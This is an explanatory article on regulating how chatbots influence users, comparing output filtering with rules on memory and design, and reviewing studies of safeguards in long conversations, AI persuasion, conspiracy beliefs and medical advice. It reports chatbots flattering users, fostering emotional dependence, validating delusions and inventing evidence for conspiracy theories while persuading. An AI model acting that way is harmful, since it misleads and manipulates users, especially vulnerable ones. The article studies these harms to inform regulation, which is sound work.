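# Regulating how conversational AI influences users' trust and decisions

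## How does regulating a chatbot's influence differ from filtering its output?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini help with tasks such as homework, code and letters. Companion chatbots such as Replika offer a continuing personal relationship with a character the user can confide in, but many people also tell general-purpose chatbots about their private lives. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% of whom had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation.

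Companies and lawmakers have two broad ways of responding to harmful chatbot conversations. Output filtering means blocking, refusing or rewriting single messages because of what they contain. Regulating influence means making rules about how a chatbot changes a user's beliefs, trust, feelings or decisions, whether or not any one message is objectionable. The early legal debate was mostly about content. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, listed five risks (harmful content, discrimination, misinformation, disclosure of private facts and copyright infringement) and argued that competition among chatbots and other sources of information would curb several of them better than direct prohibitions. This argument is reasonable for false statements, which a rival source can correct, but much less useful for a user who has grown attached to a chatbot,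 because access to a second one doesn't undo the attachment.

### What shapes a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot's underlying model is first trained to predict text. The developer then shapes its manner, helpfulness and refusals through post-training, often by using reinforcement learning to reward answers that human raters prefer or that fit the developer's guidelines. Small choices at this stage have large effects on manner. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic, which makes Claude, described a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The company gave three models real conversations begun by older versions of Claude, some of which had perhaps drifted into flattery, and measured how often the new models changed course. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes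 the gap to having trained Haiku to push back more, to a degree that could feel excessive to users, and having reduced that tendency in Opus.

A chatbot's provider adds a system prompt to the trained model, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation. A company that builds a product on another company's model can write its own system prompt. Many products also have memory, which stores information from earlier conversations and inserts it into later ones. Finally, the interface includes the chatbot's name, voice, notifications and reminders. In August 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began suggesting that users take a break during long sessions. In announcing this change, it acknowledged that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

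### How output filtering works

Filtering starts inside the model, which the developer teaches during post-training to decline certain requests. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm and to use supportive language instead. A newer technique, which OpenAI calls safe completions, teaches the model to give a partial or general answer where full detail would be dangerous.

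The next layer is classifiers, separate models that scan a conversation as it happens and estimate whether it falls into a prohibited category. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier flags a user's message, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. OpenAI also uses classifiers on the model's replies and automatically blocks those they identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stricter settings for minors and logged-out users.

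Crisis detection uses the same tools for a different purpose. On Claude's consumer site, a classifier detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. In ChatGPT, the model itself refers people to a crisis line. California law now requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for suicidal ideation and self-harm, and New York has required them to make reasonable efforts at detection and referral since November 2025. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), written for its chatbot Pi under the California law, commits the company to acknowledging distress immediately and referring users to local crisis services.

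These methods work well on the harms they target. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, includes tests using single messages with no prior conversation. Without help from classifiers, the model responded harmlessly to 99.28% of potentially risky messages about suicide and self-harm, and refused only 0.09% of innocent questions on the same subject. Classifiers can also be very effective where they are the main defence. Anthropic reports that its first set of classifiers against dangerous misuse cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. In outside tests, Common Sense Media (2026) posed as users aged 13 to 17 and found that Claude brought up crisis resources and held firm when the testers pushed back or changed the subject.

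Filters suit these cases because the text itself is dangerous. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever reads them, so a system can assess them without knowing who is asking or what happened earlier. Filters still have drawbacks, even here. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, and some described safety mechanisms that stigmatised the people they were supposed to protect.

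### What counts as influence

Influence is any change in a user's beliefs, trust, feelings or decisions that interacting with a chatbot causes. Most of it is harmless, such as when someone asks for a film suggestion and watches something new.

Persuasion is influence through reasons or information, whether true or false. For example, a chatbot might persuade a user to buy a smaller car by comparing running costs and repair records. Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's ability to decide. A companion chatbot manipulates a user if it responds to a goodbye by saying it will be miserable alone, and the user stays another half hour out of guilt. Laws against manipulation use narrower tests than this definition.

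Trust here means a readiness to depend on the chatbot without checking. For example, a traveller whose last ten questions got correct answers stops looking up train times elsewhere, which is sensible as long as the answers stay correct. Over-reliance is accepting the chatbot's advice when it is wrong, as when the same traveller misses the last train because the chatbot gave an old timetable. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other relationships, as when a man takes every quarrel at work to his companion app and no longer rings his sister.

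A transcript may contain good evidence of any of these, but they are all facts about a person. The timetable answer would not have harmed someone who checked it.

### One example, two approaches

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a companion chatbot that remembers the next day that a child has been feeling lonely. The chatbot says that it missed the child and will always be there. If the child feels that nobody understands, it suggests coming back to talk again.

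Filtering would not catch this exchange. Refusal training does not apply, because the child has requested nothing dangerous. Classifiers for sexual content, violence and self-harm would find nothing to flag, and crisis detection is not triggered because loneliness is not suicidal ideation. A human moderator reading any one of the messages would probably pass it too, since kind relatives say much the same things.

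Over two months, the same messages can affect a child in different ways. Memory makes the companion seem to know the child. Unlike a friend, it is available at any hour and never has a bad day. The child may start taking every disappointment to it first and put less effort into friendships that are slower and sometimes unkind. Or the child may feel better and go out to play. The messages are identical in both cases, so checking them can't show which is happening.

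Picano and Niyato (2026) formalise this in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*. They divide a user's relationship with a chatbot into five stages: instrumental use (0), attributing thoughts and feelings to the system (1), adapting one's behaviour to its perceived social role (2), attachment that extends into daily life (3), and the displacement of human relationships (4). The chance of moving from stage z to stage z′ is P(z′ | z, a, x), where a is the type of reply and x describes the user. An ordinary filter checks only the reply, without using z or x. Their system estimates the user's current stage from cues in the user's messages. It may choose a type of reply only if some plan of later replies keeps the probability of avoiding the harmful stages, over a fixed number of turns, at or above 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the designer will tolerate.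 This condition must hold under the least favourable of several models of how the user might react.

So the chatbot might be allowed to say "I missed you" to an adult at stage 0 but not to a child at stage 3. In simulations where protective replies had only a weak effect, this planning reduced harm while remaining about as useful as a filter with memory. However, the users were simulated, and nobody yet knows the real values of P for a lonely ten-year-old, so the approach is best read as a precise description of what a filter leaves out.

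A filter might catch some of the companion's lines. Anthropic noted with approval that Claude Opus 5 was less likely than its predecessor to tell people at risk of suicide that it was unconditionally available, although such statements do not usually help anyone to harm themselves. A provider can train a model not to make that promise, but the companion will still remember everything and answer at any hour.

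A regulator concerned with influence would therefore look instead at whether the product retains what a child confides from one day to the next, whether its developer trained it to act like a friend, and what happens to children who use it for months. The EU's proposed KIDS Act, which a later section covers, takes roughly this approach.

### Safeguards in long conversations

The child's case would be a problem even for perfect filters, and in practice filters also become less reliable as conversations get longer. In an August 2025 statement, published amid reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade over long ones. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should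 have prevented. OpenAI added that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of what they scanned. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) includes a simulated conversation on a companion app in which a content filter interrupted explicit talk of suicide only at turn 18, and the conversation resumed at turn 19.

Anthropic also reports lower rates of appropriate responses in longer conversations than to single messages. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer test conversations. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 99.28% on single messages and 69% (±9 points) in the longer tests.

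That gap needs careful interpretation, because a long conversation counts as a success only if the model behaves well throughout, and the simulated user may be trying to steer it towards harm. A model that slipped independently on 0.72% of messages would still get through ten turns without a slip about 93% of the time. Such slips could explain the whole fall only if the conversations ran to about fifty turns. Otherwise, the rest must be due to harder material or a real weakening in the model's behaviour. The 69% score was also measured without a system prompt, and it rose to 90% with the one Anthropic uses on its consumer site.

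Peart and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the length of a conversation from how distress appears in it. With three community mental health support workers in London, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks such as replying to a friend and cooking with what is in the cupboard. They added five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of them a crisis by itself. One version had all five cues in the last message, while the other had one each at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, in passing remarks such as an apology for being slow after sleeping badly. Two of the support workers set the minimum response they would expect in each scenario, and the researchers compared each model's final reply with it.

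GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59% of conversations when the cues appeared together and in 3% when they were scattered. Grok 4.3 fell from 41% to 3%, DeepSeek V4 from 39% to 6%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 26% to 4%. The Claude models fell less, Opus 5 from 97% to 87% and Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%. The support workers' expectations barely changed between the two versions. Both versions were equally long, so length cannot explain the drop, and the models were worse at combining small cues when they were scattered.

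These numbers may not reliably rank the products, because the researchers ran the models without system prompts, reasoning or the companies' classifiers. Another Claude model graded the replies, which could have favoured the Claude models that came out best, although one of the researchers checked 80 grades without knowing which version they came from and agreed closely. The standard came from two people in one service. But none of these limitations easily explains a fall from 59% to 3% in the same model under the same grader.

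In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had a language model play users in conversations with nine chatbots. The simulated users covered five psychological vulnerabilities, including psychosis, depression and insecure attachment, and six aims, such as seeking reassurance or closeness. Across 810 conversations, the chatbots' concerning behaviour increased from turn to turn. It was worst when ordinary supportiveness reinforced a user's particular vulnerability, such as when a chatbot validated the suspicions of someone prone to psychosis. The chatbots showed much less of it with simulated users who had no vulnerability. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that this kind of harm is "largely invisible" to filters that check single responses. They instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, so the rates are weak evidence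 of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Most of the newer models tested did better than the older ones.

Companies also report progress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80% after an October 2025 update. According to The Decoder, the company also claimed more than 95% reliability in longer and harder conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk came from the broader context rather than an explicit request. I think the trend is real only if it holds up in tests with scattered cues like those of Peart and colleagues, and the companies have not reported such tests.

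### Monitoring whole conversations

One remedy is to let safeguards take account of warning signs from earlier in a conversation or from previous ones. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT draws on them in later chats when a serious concern arises. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. In the company's own tests of long conversations, with these summaries and related changes in training, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI published these gains without the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how many failures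 remain.

Intervening early seems to help. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer than in the unaltered version, and a modest difference lasted through the five turns they tracked.

OpenAI's summaries cover self-harm and harm to others but not emotional dependence, so they don't yet help the lonely child. A monitor could in principle track dependence too, by counting late-night sessions or remarks about having nobody else, but that would create a record of a child's feelings. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes the same conflict in crisis work, where people who disclose suicidal thoughts expect privacy, but prevention often depends on sharing what they disclosed.

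### The instruments compared

Eom and colleagues sort existing regulation into three approaches: rules on content, protections for the individual user (such as warnings, age checks and notices that the user is talking to a machine), and rules on the product's design and business model. They regard content rules as necessary but suited only to the most acute harms. They doubt that warnings work, because warnings depend on users stopping once informed, and many of their interviewees knew the risks and carried on. This finding is only suggestive, since the interviewees were 20 volunteers from Reddit forums. The table divides regulation slightly more finely, by what each instrument requires in practice.

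| Instrument | What it acts on | When it acts | What a regulator must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filtering | A single message | Before or while the user receives it | Test prompts, replies, error rates |
| Crisis-detection duty | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | During the conversation | The protocol, missed cases, referrals |
| Disclosure duty | What the user knows about the system | At the start or at intervals | The notice and its timing |
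| Ban on manipulation | Techniques that impair a decision | Mostly after the event | The technique and its effect on users |
| Design duty | Memory, reminders, simulated emotion | Before release and at each update | Settings, stored data, training aims, test results |
| Professional duty | How a doctor or lawyer, say, uses AI advice | When the professional decides | The advice, the checks, the final decision |
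| Liability | Harm that has already happened | Afterwards | Transcripts, design records, evidence of cause |

The last column shows why influence is hard to regulate. An inspector can test a filter in an afternoon by sending it a thousand prompts and counting the failures. Checking that a notice appears is even easier. Showing that a product makes children dependent takes months of data on children who use it, a comparison with children who don't, and some agreement on how dependence differs from attachment. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Lawmakers are therefore tempted to regulate a feature they can inspect and hope that it is a good proxy for the effect.

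### Are design rules speech rules in disguise?

In *Regulating platform risk and design*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Daphne Keller argues that lawmakers often use words such as "design", "systems" and "risk mitigation" as euphemisms for making companies suppress lawful speech that legislators could not ban openly. Her evidence comes from laws on social media platforms, including the US Kids Online Safety Act and California's Age Appropriate Design Code. She thinks laws on privacy, security and interoperability can regulate design without changing the rules for speech, but that the two kinds of law are hard to tell apart.

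One way to tell the two apart is to ask how an inspector would catch a violation. If a law forbade companion chatbots to simulate affection in ways likely to make children dependent, an inspector would open an account as a lonely eleven-year-old, chat for a week and read the replies. "I missed you" would count against the provider, and "welcome back" probably would not. Providers would check their own compliance in the same way, and some already do. In an October 2025 addendum to its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI made emotional reliance a category of disallowed content, with a language model grading the replies. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, its GPT-Live-1 voice model scored 0.82 in that category and 0.96 on self-harm, which suggests that the model has more trouble complying with the rule on emotional reliance. Keller's objection therefore succeeds on simulated affection, because the rule governs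 what the chatbot may say, whatever the statute calls it. A regulator enforcing it would still be judging output, but would have to read a longer transcript.

The rule can still be a good one. Consumer law restricts what sellers may say to customers, and this is widely accepted. Keller was also writing about platforms that carry their users' speech, whereas a companion's words come from the provider's own product, and courts have not settled how far free-speech law protects those words. But supporters of such a rule should defend it as a restriction on expression.

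An inspector can enforce a limit on memory without judging the tone or accuracy of a chatbot's replies. Suppose the law forbids a companion chatbot to reuse, by default, what a child told it in earlier conversations. The inspector looks at what the software stores and what it loads when a new chat begins. She can also mention a dog's name on Monday and ask for it on Tuesday, reading the reply only to find out whether the chatbot reused the name. This limit is close to the privacy rules that Keller accepts. A ban on rewarding a model for longer sessions would be similar, since an inspector would look for evidence in the training records.

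The memory rule changes what a companion can say, because a companion cannot mention a bad day it has no record of. Roeingh notes that a system that forgets may miss vital context the day after a child has disclosed suicidal thoughts. The KIDS Act proposal therefore allows an exception where reuse is necessary for safety. To apply that exception, the provider has to examine what the child wrote and decide which disclosures concern safety and which only express sadness.

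## How far can a conversation with a chatbot change what people believe and do?

Transcripts alone cannot show influence, so researchers measure it with experiments, which now cover more than 100,000 persuasive conversations with chatbots. A chatbot instructed to persuade typically moves a paid participant's opinion by roughly ten points on a hundred-point scale in a conversation of around ten minutes. The effect was far smaller in an eight-week experiment that was closer to everyday use.

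### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, for example that their neighbourhood should allow denser housing, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to a chatbot with instructions to change their view or to a control chat about something neutral. Afterwards they rate the statement again. The researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, allowing for where each person started:

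rating after = a + b × rating before + τ × T + error

T is 1 for people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 0 for the control group, and τ is the effect of the persuasion in percentage points. If people who started at the same level average 63 after talking to the persuasive chatbot and 50 in the control group, τ is 13.

Subtracting the first rating from the second can mislead about the chatbot's effect. In many of these experiments the chatbot argues against whatever the participant said at the start, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time anyway, so some of the shift might have happened without the conversation. Averages also hide how much individuals changed, since an average change of thirteen points could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that one person in five moved most of the way across the scale.

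### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

Thirteen points is hard to judge without knowing how far a good human persuader could move people in the same chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 participants. The first three covered ten UK policy questions, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

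The first human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, followed by the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later added 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives average effects in percentage points.

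| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with a control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which may have been due to chance. In the main analysis, none of the 275 online workers and debaters matched the AI's average.

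The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way), so its advantage came from how much it could write. A voice assistant might lose a good part of that advantage because it can't talk much faster than people can listen. The humans were also strangers to the people they were persuading and could not paste in prepared text. A friend or a family doctor might do better than any of them.

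Chatbots compare more favorably with political advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a short video by a human advocate. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no such advantage in an earlier experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models seem to have become more persuasive than the videos. But the videos lasted a minute at most and the median chat ran to seven turns, so the chatbots also had more of people's attention.

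### Information and its cost in accuracy

The chatbots that beat the debaters used a strategy that had worked best in a much larger comparison. Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers had 76,977 UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. They varied model size, post-training, the persuasive strategy in the prompt, and whether the model tailored its arguments to the participant.

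Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. In the more successful post-training method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would persuade. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made a small open model, Llama 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A rule that covered only the largest models would therefore miss some very persuasive ones.

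Model size mattered less. The researchers estimated that a model ten times larger than the current frontier would gain 1.6 percentage points in persuasiveness, and one a hundred times larger would gain 3.2. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 had added 3.5. Personalisation mattered even less than size. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Neither result is much of a guide to the influence of a chatbot someone has used for a year, because both come from brief exchanges with strangers.

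The most persuasive prompt was an instruction to focus on facts and evidence. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and 75% among models that had only their developers' post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues later found the same pattern among people as well as machines. Their AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. They do not know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given reader, or readers might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

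Chen and colleagues found that the same prompt made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. A regulator therefore could not assume that one test prompt would bring out the most persuasive behaviour in every product.

Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. In the large UK experiments, an automated checker that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The share was lower with the information prompt than with other prompts: 62% against 78% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and 56% against 70% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Nearly 30% of the claims in conversations with those settings were inaccurate, compared with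 16% on average.

The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but persuaded no better. This is encouraging, because a developer could in principle remove the false claims without making the model much less persuasive. Users are unlikely to spot the false claims themselves. In the experiments with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

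### Beliefs in conspiracy theories

Some of the earliest evidence in this field showed a benefit. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that talking to a chatbot could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Across nine such trials, belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the approach to theories about current events.

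Chatbots can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned each a chatbot that argued for or against it. Standard GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 11.9 when it argued in favour. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemical trails from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of invented evidence.

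A second chatbot then corrected the false claims, and that participant's confidence fell to 10%. On average, corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Large changes of mind were also more common when the chatbot argued against a theory than when it argued for one. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory and 7% moved that far towards it. Still, the corrections came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly what each person had heard, and a user misled at home gets no such correction.

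### Getting people to act

Most of these studies measure opinions, which matter to a campaign or a seller mainly if they lead to action. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in elections in three countries and concluded that the dialogues "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). But voting intentions are survey answers, and they may not match how people vote.

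Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a persuasive chat with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

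Across the conditions, changes in opinion were almost uncorrelated with increases in signatures (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match). The information prompt was among the best for changing opinions and the worst of eight strategies for collecting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A chatbot can therefore get people to act without changing their minds, and a regulator who tested only for changes of opinion would miss this effect.

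The pattern was similar for donations. In their fourth experiment with human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a control chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Here the AI did rely on facts, but these were about what a donation would achieve.

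Giving away part of a £1 windfall and signing a petition are both small sacrifices, so these experiments don't show that a chatbot can persuade someone to make a large one, such as emptying a savings account.

### Who changes, and for how long

The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue. It was 7.0 percentage points for people at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge and 5.4 for those at the 75th. The lead was also larger among people who initially agreed less, at 8.7 points for those at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 for those at the 75th, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. It was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups the researchers examined. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not measure the AI's total effect on each group.

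Costello and colleagues estimated the gap between a participant's belief after a chatbot argued for a theory and after it argued against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of people and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction. Frequent users of AI and, to a small extent, better-educated people were harder to move. Age and political identity made no reliable difference. These are correlations, so they don't prove that using AI more would protect anyone, but they suggest that unearned trust makes people more vulnerable to persuasion than old age does.

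Trust in the particular chatbot also matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning about persuasive AI roughly halved the change in people's views. All of these experiments recruited adults, so the results may not hold for children.

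Most of the effect wears off. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 re-rated the policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither still had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A change that fades within months could still decide a vote held a week after the conversation, and any signature or payment it prompted would remain in place after it faded.

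### Persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all of these studies, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned subject with a model instructed to change their minds. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. These conditions are very different from everyday uses such as planning a holiday with a chatbot.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to normal use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It was to do this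 only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per relevant conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on basic income, these effects would have been worth about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

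The main obstacle was that people seldom talked about anything relevant. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted participants had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Low exposure does not explain the whole difference, because a passing remark is also much weaker than a sustained argument. Even if the effect came entirely from the 60% who saw a mention, it was only about 0.057 standard deviations per person, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

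Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to achieve much, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. Their results are good evidence against the fear that chatbots are quietly changing whole populations' views on subjects nobody asked about. They are weaker evidence about questions that users raise themselves, such as which pension to choose, because the chatbot then doesn't have to introduce the subject. In a side experiment, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. When the assistant had instructions to present social media favourably, participants' views of it became more positive by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The initial change was about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, though the subjects were different.

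### Medical questions

According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people make medical decisions with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to choose a response and name the conditions that might be responsible. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

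Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response just as often and named relevant conditions more often.

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important details. The models were also sensitive to wording. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Yet each model mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of its conversations, roughly twice as often as its users named one in their final answers.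 The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were little better than chance at picking the right ones.

Evidence that chatbots are persuasive does not show that people make good decisions with them. GPT-4o can shift belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 points but can't help people recognise a haemorrhage, and these are different tasks. A persuader knows the conclusion in advance and only needs to move someone towards it, whereas an adviser has to get the facts from a frightened or inexperienced person and then make one recommendation stand out.

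The participants were imagining an illness, and the three models are now old, but newer products are not obviously safe. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the size of such failures depends partly on how the test is set up. Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with simulated patients, who did better than the real people and predicted their results only weakly. Safety tests that rely on simulated users could have the same weakness.

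### What accuracy checks leave out

An output filter could check each factual claim a chatbot makes, and this would help. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

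The remaining 4.6 points are harder to remove. Even in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by about five points. A chatbot can make an imaginary government cover-up seem likely using only accurate statements, by describing real cover-ups at length and leaving out the evidence against the imaginary one. Gaps in a model's knowledge can have a similar effect unintentionally. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that political chatbots can spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when told to be truthful, because of imbalances in the models' knowledge.

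Whether this is persuasion or manipulation depends on the definition. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, count misrepresenting information as manipulative if it is likely to degrade someone's decision-making. This could include a misleading selection of facts. They also point out that persuading people with honest reasons can cause harm. For example, someone might persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient, and a filter would not flag that advice.

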